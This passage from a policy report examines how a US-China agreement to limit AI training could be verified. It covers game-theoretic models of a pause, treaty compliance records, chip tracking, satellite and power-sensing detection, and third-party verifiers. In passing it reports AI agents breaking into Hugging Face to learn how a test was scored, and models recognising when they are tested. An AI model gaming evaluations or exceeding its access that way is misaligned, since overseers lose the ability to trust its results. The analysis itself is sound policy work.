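For AI, the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets may be severe. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025), Christopher Ford, who worked on arms control in the first Trump administration, doubts that states will accept inspections that reach inside AI systems. He points out that showing an inspector a model's weights would amount to handing over the weapon. Even details of the training data could help an adversary corrupt it.

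An agreement might avoid this by checking only the hardware. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a fairly modest rule of this kind, under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. A large cluster of chips is easier to find than most laboratories because it needs a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its work.

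Daley places AI somewhere between missile silos and fermenters, two examples from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Missile silos are large and have no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections should harm the United States less than China, since private companies own the American data centres and the press writes about them constantly. But American laboratories are ahead, so Chinese inspectors would probably find more worth copying. Each government could reasonably think it was giving away more than the other.

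Daley accepts that better technology can ease the problem by letting states learn more from a distance, but argues that better monitoring can also leave less room for agreement. The AI tools that would spot a forbidden training run can also be used to draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. A series of simple reports on chip use, combined with satellite pictures and data on power consumption and hiring, might reveal when a laboratory expects to finish its next model. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could extract from the data that inspectors have already stored.

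In Daley's account, this can become a cycle. A government that fears such inferences releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then uses better analysis and asks for more access, and the first government becomes even more cautious.

Whether this happens depends on which effect is larger. If better satellites and analysis let each country check the other without its cooperation, a deal could become possible, as Coe and Vaynman found for the Cold War. Daley's cycle applies mainly where states still need access to each other's facilities. He proposes designing monitoring to show whether a country is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country check what left the building. He admits that no one has shown this would work against a determined state, and he assumes that both governments want the deal.

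### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work and about the treaty's wording. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

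Daley observes that both numbers reflected political decisions about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not expert calculations. He draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, who argues that instruments alone cannot determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can work out how small an explosion a network of sensors would detect, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

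People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can take advantage of uncertainty about whether cheating would be detected. In the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but it was unclear how well muffling would work and whether a state could dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents assumed it would be easy and concluded that the treaty was unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

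A limit on AI would invite the same argument. Someone would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and what to do about a run that a company splits among several data centres. The objections would all sound technical, but some would expose real flaws and others would be attempts to kill the agreement by setting a standard that nothing could meet.

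Ford agrees that judging compliance involves policy choices, such as whether to worry more about false alarms or missed violations. But he insists that some assessments are better than others, and that analysts have to resist pressure both to find violations and to overlook them. The formula for detection leads to a similar view. If two people agree on G and L, the required chance of detection follows, but they may never agree on those values.

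### Why the response window may shrink during a pause

Verification that is adequate at first could also become inadequate later. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which a leader and a follower both pause their AI development for three years. He asks how long complying stays in both sides' interest.

The follower begins six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would take about 12 months to catch up. It would advance quickly at first by absorbing what the leader already knows, but this would get harder as the gap closed, and it would have to rely on its own slower research for the rest.

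Both countries stop improving their models during the pause, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but that research capacity doubles only every twelve because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A government that breaks the agreement later therefore starts from the same model with much more hardware. If the follower broke the agreement at month 12, it could catch up in 8.6 months. At month 24, it could do so in 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries would be the same as at the start of the pause, but the leader would have less than half as long to respond.

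The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter the follower. Gan gives each outcome a value:

- breaking out without being stopped in time is worth 3.2
- both complying is worth 2.5
- both racing is worth 1.0
- waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6

A country that breaks out successfully gains 0.7 over complying. If the other side detects the breakout in time, it resumes development and the race restarts, which leaves the cheater 1.5 worse off. The formula then gives a required detection chance of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%, which matches Gan's result. The threat to resume is believable because the other side would rather race than wait.

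To reach a 32% chance of detection within a shorter window, monitoring has to detect violations faster. Gan measures this speed as the average number of times a month that inspectors would uncover a secret programme. With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 is enough, which means an average wait of about 31 months before discovery. With a 5.7-month window, the rate has to double.

Faster monitoring costs more, and each country will pay for it only as long as the agreement's value minus this cost exceeds the payoff of 1.0 it could get by racing.

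| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the agreement after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would consider it worthwhile.

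Two changes would each make the agreement last longer. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, a catastrophe would be less likely as long as both complied. That would make complying more valuable and cheating less tempting, and the agreement would last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to month 31.8. The model stops there because the three-year pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. Each change is applied separately to the same baseline, so the extra months can't be added together.

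Other changes shorten the agreement, again one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower also has less time to answer a breakout by the leader as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
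| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

The fourth row matters for China because the United States would also accumulate chips during a pause, so a secret American programme would speed up too. Gan's baseline leaves this out and assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The last row suggests that helping China catch up in chips could make a deal harder to enforce, even though it might make the deal look fairer.

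Gan's single-author working paper uses an illustrative calibration. He says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he takes the main features of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The figures in months are therefore useful for comparing agreements, but not as forecasts. They also depend heavily on several of his choices.

Whether the agreement holds depends partly on the size of the danger. The values above imply a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is about 80% in the scenario that supplies the rest of the calibration. At that level, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably destroy both sides, so its threat to resume is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month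 10.4. At a much lower level of danger, the agreement holds for hardly any time because cooperation is worth too little to justify the monitoring.

Gan also treats the race as decided once the follower overtakes the paused leader. Yet in his simulation, a leader that paused for the full three years would still be the first to develop AI better than any human expert. His results apply only if even a temporary lead for the follower would do lasting harm.

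The 32% standard may also be politically unworkable, because a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The standard deters a calculating government, which would lose too much in the other 32% of cases, but senators would probably not consider it adequate. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take a monitoring rate of 0.19, more than three times the most that either country would pay for.

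The model also leaves out the security risk of transparency. Gan treats monitoring as an expense, like paying for inspectors and equipment, and notes that his game does not cover the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. If faster monitoring also exposed more secrets, governments would reach their limit before month 18.9.

The basic mechanism needs only frozen models and growing computing power, so it does not depend on these numbers. This suggests limiting data-centre construction as well as model training. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if its research capacity stopped growing. Such a limit would also hold back ordinary commercial AI, making it a much larger sacrifice than pausing at the frontier. Gan instead suggests restarting on an earlier date, or adding a detection standard that gets stricter as the pause goes on.

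### The record that critics cite

Many American critics think China would not comply with an AI treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German rearmament after Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. In *No to an AI armistice with China*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the analyst Sean Durns adds that American spies might miss a violation because China broke up much of their network there about fifteen years ago. He also thinks politicians who have championed an agreement are slow to admit that it is failing.

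The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for this view. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention has never had an inspection system. Cheating is roughly what the formula would predict when detection is unlikely and no penalty has been agreed, so the case is better evidence about unverified promises than about inspected ones.

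The INF Treaty has a more mixed record. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence did find the missile without inspectors, but five years of complaints did not make Russia give it up. The treaty failed more in enforcement than in detection. Five years is also far too long for any of the response windows in Gan's model.

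The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Moscow said it would keep to the limits on numbers, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had openly stopped cooperating because of a war unrelated to the treaty's subject, and a crisis over Taiwan could do the same to an AI agreement.

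All three are Soviet or Russian cases, and China belonged to neither the INF Treaty nor New START. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China comes mainly from trade, where they say Beijing takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. Durns lists official Chinese falsehoods on subjects from COVID-19 to spy balloons. This record is a reason not to rely on China's word, but serious proposals for limiting AI already assume that a party may cheat. Coe and Vaynman say that sufficient monitoring leaves no need for trust. The critics' more important claim is that sufficient monitoring of AI is impossible, and past violations of other treaties cannot settle that.

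They have a stronger case about the difference between the two political systems. Journalists, courts and disgruntled employees might expose an American violation that inspectors missed, but would be less likely to expose a Chinese one. Ford makes a similar point about an old proposal to let citizens police their own governments' compliance, which he thought would work best in the countries that needed it least. Equal inspection rights would therefore give China more assurance than they would give the United States. Washington could reasonably ask for greater inspection rights than Beijing's, though Beijing would probably disagree.

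### Chinese doubts about the United States

Chinese distrust is more about American intentions than secret cheating. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, reports that it is widely believed in China that American rules on AI form an exclusive system and that security is a pretext for containing China. If this belief is right, an agreement to limit AI could be another means of containment, even if Washington fully complied with it.

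A Chinese negotiator could also point to the agreements that the United States has left. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Washington gave reasons for each decision and mostly used the exit procedures that the treaties provided, but it left the Iran deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. China can use verification to check whether the United States is secretly training a larger model, but not to find out whether the next president will openly cancel the agreement.

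Changes of government may also help. Jane Vaynman's later book on how arms control agreements come about finds that the uncertainty created by a leadership transition can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. This helps explain why rivals sign agreements at unexpected moments, but it is less reassuring to a government that wants an agreement to outlast the leader who signed it.

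Xiao also writes that Western governments tend to believe rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Without that trust, the risks of formal cooperation on sensitive technology can seem to outweigh the benefits. Beijing might therefore see an American offer of mutual inspections, meant to create confidence, as a demand for access that the United States has not earned.

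She proposes attempting only steps that require little trust, such as reporting AI accidents, discussing misuse and keeping a line of communication open in a crisis. The aim would be to make miscalculation less likely. In the formula, G is small for these steps but not for a pause, where a side that cheated successfully might gain a decisive lead.

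## What can be checked, and how?

More ambitious steps need a way to detect cheating, and how hard that is depends on the rule. Daley considers a rule requiring advance declaration of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would allow declared runs of any size, but checking compliance would take most of the work needed to verify a limit or a pause.

A developer could break the rule by training in a data centre that inspectors do not know about, or by training in a known one and misreporting what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a developer needs only one such gap to cheat. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each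 layer could in principle check the whole rule by itself, so if one missed a violation, another could still catch it.

The technical methods for verifying compliance are mostly unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 survey by Scher and Thiergart, estimates how long many of them would take to develop. Those estimates are now two years old.

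### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors would start with chips because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates and packages nearly all frontier AI chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

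Inspectors would record every chip's serial number at each factory and track the chip through testing, packaging and shipping to a data centre. The owner would have to report any later sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare a random sample of chips with the register. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had removed chips. The START nuclear treaty set a precedent by allowing each side to monitor the gates of certain missile plants continuously.

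Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. The chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and a fast reply would prove that the chip was near the server, because signals take time to travel. To stop another machine from answering in its place, the chip would add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nvidia's H100 already contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from a government with physical access to the chip.

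A chip register shows other governments who owns how much computing power and where it is. An enemy could use the locations to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and because the information in a register is far less sensitive than records of what the chips compute.

The main weakness is the stock of chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect investigators to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That could still be enough for several very large clusters. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal which building it is in.

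New chips are easier to track than existing ones if every factory cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor. China would then have to open the chipmaker SMIC to foreign inspection while American export controls make the country more dependent on it. The obstacle is political, since a chip register and inspections need no new technology.

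### Finding undeclared data centres

If some chips are missing from the register, inspectors have to look for the buildings that might house them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reliably reveal a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment stands out because the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

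The estimate relies on a test of a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate rests on this single analysis of public data. Smaller sites might also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

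How useful this is depends on the threshold. The table combines their findings with a rough calculation of how long each cluster would take to complete a training run, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
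| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling equipment | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years | 9.5 months |

Satellites are fairly well suited to checking a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden cluster too small for them to find would need most of a year or longer to reach it, which would give intelligence agencies time to learn of the cluster by other means. Satellites are much less useful for the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could exceed that limit in a month.

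The figure of 10,000 also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips and use the search for buildings as a backup.

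Electricity records could help narrow the search. Unlike most offices and shops, a large data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Most of them probably have nothing to do with frontier AI. Inspectors would also need the local power company's cooperation, whereas a government can take satellite pictures without anyone's permission.

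Satellite images reveal little that a rival's intelligence service could not already collect. Inspecting a suspicious building may reveal much more, because the building could be a secret military site unrelated to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

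Without a search for hidden sites, inspectors would see only the chips that governments chose to show them. If chip tracking works, this search matters most when an agreement begins, because no new chips would reach hidden sites afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search to fail before the other steps as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

### Confirming what declared chips computed

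Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. The operator would declare every large job, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 95% of them, 720,000 remain unexplained. At the speed assumed in the table, these would provide about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold, so one site would need about eight years to complete a forbidden run in its unexplained hours. If a country had 50 such sites, however, their unexplained hours would add up to the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

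Accounting for the computation used in training is also harder than adding up chip-hours. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. Inspectors would have to judge whether the extra computation really came from this repetition.

**Signed hardware records.** A chip could produce evidence of what it computed. At the end of a job, it would calculate a fingerprint of the code, the data and the finished model. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. The chip would then sign it with a secret key. An inspector could later calculate the fingerprint of the material the developer declared and check whether it matches the signed one.

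The operator might delete a record that shows a violation. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would use secure boot, which stops a chip from running with unapproved system software. The approved software would record every job. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties apply an agreed program to data that neither shows the other. Inspectors could then learn that a run had stayed below the threshold without seeing the model.

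Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, running safety tests on AI while keeping the material confidential. The pilot shows that willing partners can use the technique, but not that it would stop a government from cheating.

Hardware security has a poor record against attackers far weaker than a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in certain Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

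**Partial re-running.** Inspectors can also repeat part of a computation. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model. Inspectors would pick some of the intervals between these saved states at random, start from the earlier state, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrived at approximately the later one. If a share f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat k of them, they will catch at least one false interval with a probability of

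1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the record is false, checking 30 intervals gives a 96% chance of finding a problem, however long the run was, so inspectors need far less computing power than the developer. This calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the test, but researchers have shown that a developer can sometimes fake results well enough to pass. Inspectors would need further tests to catch those fakes.

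Re-running exposes a developer's most valuable secrets, including its code and the model itself. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers. The inspected side would control every connection to the outside, search people as they left and let out only an agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail". No such centre exists yet. Scher and Thiergart gave re-running a medium chance of being feasible after one to five years of development.

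**Limits on connections between chips.** Slowing the exchange of data between chips could make large training runs impractical without inspectors having to read any code. Thousands of chips training one large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text in and out. Scher and Thiergart would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras.

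Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year with existing equipment. It would suit a site that had declared no large training, but could slow legitimate services that handle images or video. New training methods that need less communication could make it ineffective.

Inspectors could also record samples of the data passing between chips and compare them with what the declared work should produce. The most thorough version would require companies to redesign hardware they now keep secret. It would also require them to leave the data unencrypted or share the keys, which could make theft easier.

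### Tests of power and current sensing

Sensors outside a chip are attractive because they need not reveal the model or the code. The evidence that they can work is recent. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeat the same cycle of calculations together, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a program that follows this rhythm even when its pace drifts.

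In tests on simulated data-centre power use, the program looked for training at a site whose operator claimed it was only answering users' requests. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways an operator might disguise the training, and only one worked. This method hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest ones. In small-scale training, producing an equally good model with this disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute.

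This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they feared that an operator could make training look like ordinary use at an extra cost of about 20%. But they wanted verification to make cheating at least a hundred times harder. A disguise that doubles or even quadruples the cost might deter a company, but not a government that expects a decisive advantage. The results may also be worse outside a simulation, because a real data centre runs many jobs at once on varied equipment.

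*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a further test on real hardware, in which sensors from the company Amodo Design measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200. The recordings cover training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. Some also contain training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as ordinary use, the kind of false report that inspectors would need to catch. The test covered only one chip, which is far from the scale of a data centre with tens of thousands.

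Scher and Thiergart suggest using a baseline to make such measurements more reliable. Inspectors would see the code once, record the chips' power use while it ran, and afterwards check only that the power use still matched. Companies would have to show their code again whenever they changed it substantially. Inspectors would also have to be sure they had seen the real code, because a false baseline would make every later comparison worthless.

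### Asking the people who would know

A secret training run needs staff as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers publicly named and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. If a government keeps the group to 30, the chance falls to 26%.

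A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their company had declared, so that they could recognise false statements. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to cut off contact. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reported a government project might also need asylum for themselves and their family.

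Interviews could expose violations even when no one wants to confess, because people who lie together have to keep their stories consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Engineers also know sensitive information unrelated to compliance, so both sides would have to agree on a narrow list of questions. Scher proposes that the engineer's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect secrets but also discourage engineers from accusing their government.

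Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the permission of the country being checked, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages and following payments for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from intelligence agencies. But this kind of evidence is hard to share without revealing its source.

All three methods exist today. They also make the technical methods harder to defeat, since tampering with a chip or a sensor requires people who might reveal it. It is unclear how reliable the three methods are, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer of them as AI systems do more of the research. It would probably still need some people, if only to run the data centres.

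### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Even perfect checks on training compute would not show how capable a model is. As algorithms improve, developers could soon train equally capable models with less compute than a fixed threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take an eighth of that, which puts it below the threshold. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in five weeks instead of nine and a half months. Governments could lower the threshold, but then they would have to find smaller clusters.

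Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement to limit compute could hold back a particular AI ability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop.

A threshold for training also does not count the computing a model uses at run time, and many models can solve harder problems if they use more computing on each answer. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from how people use and adapt models after the main training run, and think that agreements may have to cover these stages too. The checks described so far would not cover them, because limits on connections between chips are designed to allow ordinary use, and Kimpson and colleagues' program detects only training.

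To check how people use a model, inspectors would need to know where every copy is running. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep the model in a few closely guarded data centres. That is impossible for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Copying also makes compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. A developer that trains its model on the answers of a better one benefits from the compute used to train that better model, so the compute it declares for its own training run understates what its model can do. If Chinese companies are copying American models, as the US government says, the same compute threshold in both countries would restrict the Chinese companies less than the American companies they copy.

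Governments can partly make up for these gaps by testing models directly, though only models they know exist. Scher suggests looking for gains in ability that the declared compute and research do not explain. Such a gain would be a reason to investigate but would not prove cheating, because researchers cannot yet predict well how much a given amount of training will improve a model. Recent models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results less reliable.

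### Checking research

Scher's paper lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with agreements that also restrict research. They include whistleblowers, interviews, advance review of research plans, statements from several employees that no forbidden project is under way, and inspectors who work permanently inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

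Research is much harder to find than a large training run. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

The results of secret research are easier to control than the research itself. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually has to test its ideas at scale. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large declared training run, they could look for methods that nobody had reported. A cheat could then benefit from its secret research only by training in a hidden data centre.

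Reviewing code would expose a company's most valuable ideas. Scher proposes having an AI system read the code and tell human inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. Scher and Thiergart gave such confidential inspection a medium chance of being feasible within one to four years. Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector to be competent and hard to deceive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored are a reason for caution.

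Scher also warns that governments could use many of these measures to watch political opponents or suppress legitimate science. The risk is obvious for interviews and monitoring of work computers in a country without independent courts.

### What is ready and what needs years

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the main methods. The times are how long they thought each method would take to develop, counting from November 2024.

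| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Visual satellite search | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Continuous monitoring of data-centre gates | High | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power use with a baseline | High | Under 2 years |
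| Remote checks of chip location | High | 2–4 years |
| Confirming that the model tested is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The secure processors in the last row would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed box and record or restrict what the chip does. They would be easier to secure than the AI chip because they can be much simpler and slower.

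Baker and colleagues give no dates, but their judgement is similar. They expect methods that rely on people to need little preparation, but they think a state could probably get around methods that rely on chips and sensors unless there is substantial progress on them. In early 2025, most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for secure processors of this kind, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related hardware. The 2026 tests of power and current sensing are progress on one of these problems, but not yet a working system.

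Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about data centres already known to inspectors. If nobody can tell what the chips are doing, the operator can switch them off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This would work for a pause, but poorly for a rule that only requires declarations, because an honest company would lose its business if the instruments could not show what its chips were doing.

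These estimates suggest that, for a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, governments could soon track new chips, count those at declared sites, search for large hidden clusters and question staff. They could also prevent large training runs at sites that had declared none. Establishing exactly what a busy commercial data centre had computed, without reading its code, would take years of further work.

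Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who can read the code does not need a secure processor to summarise it. The methods that governments could use first are therefore often the most intrusive, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security worst at the start. Less intrusive methods may not be ready in time. If governments began work on secure processors only after signing a pause, development would take two years even by the shortest estimate, while Gan's baseline agreement holds for 18.9 months.

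## Who could act as the third party?

American and Chinese officials could check each other's compliance by reading code, inspecting data centres and questioning engineers. They could instead give some of this work to a third-party verifier, a body that belongs to neither side and judges whether each complies. The verifier would not need the power to punish anyone, but it would have to do something the two countries cannot do themselves because they distrust each other.

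### What a third party could add

A third party could hold secrets that neither state would show the other. For example, its inspector could read the code for an American training run and tell Beijing only that the run had stayed below the limit. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, provided the inspector kept the code secret. Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations inspection teams there. An AI verifier storing secrets from leading laboratories in both countries would attract capable intelligence services, so it would be safer if it kept very little.

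A third party could also judge ambiguous evidence. In August 1997, instruments recorded a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, and American officials suspected a secret nuclear test. University seismologists, using data from several countries, placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear test. The seismologists succeeded because physical measurements could settle the question and anyone could repeat their analysis.

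Intent is harder to establish. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, points to the 2015 pledge by Xi and President Obama that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. The pledge was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A neutral panel might establish that an AI agent had entered a Chinese network from an American data centre, but it would struggle to determine whether anyone had ordered the agent to do so.

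Finally, a third party could make an accusation credible to other countries. Outsiders struggle to check the findings of national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues note. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly declare Russia in breach until December 2018. A finding from a neutral body might have persuaded them sooner.

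Such a finding does not always persuade a government that has made up its mind. In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded Iraq two weeks later. In an agreement between two great powers, the most important audience for a finding is the other great power, which will have its own intelligence. The verifier's findings would probably have more influence on allies, chip-making countries and domestic critics, whose support each government would need to respond to a violation.

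### When is a verifier believed?

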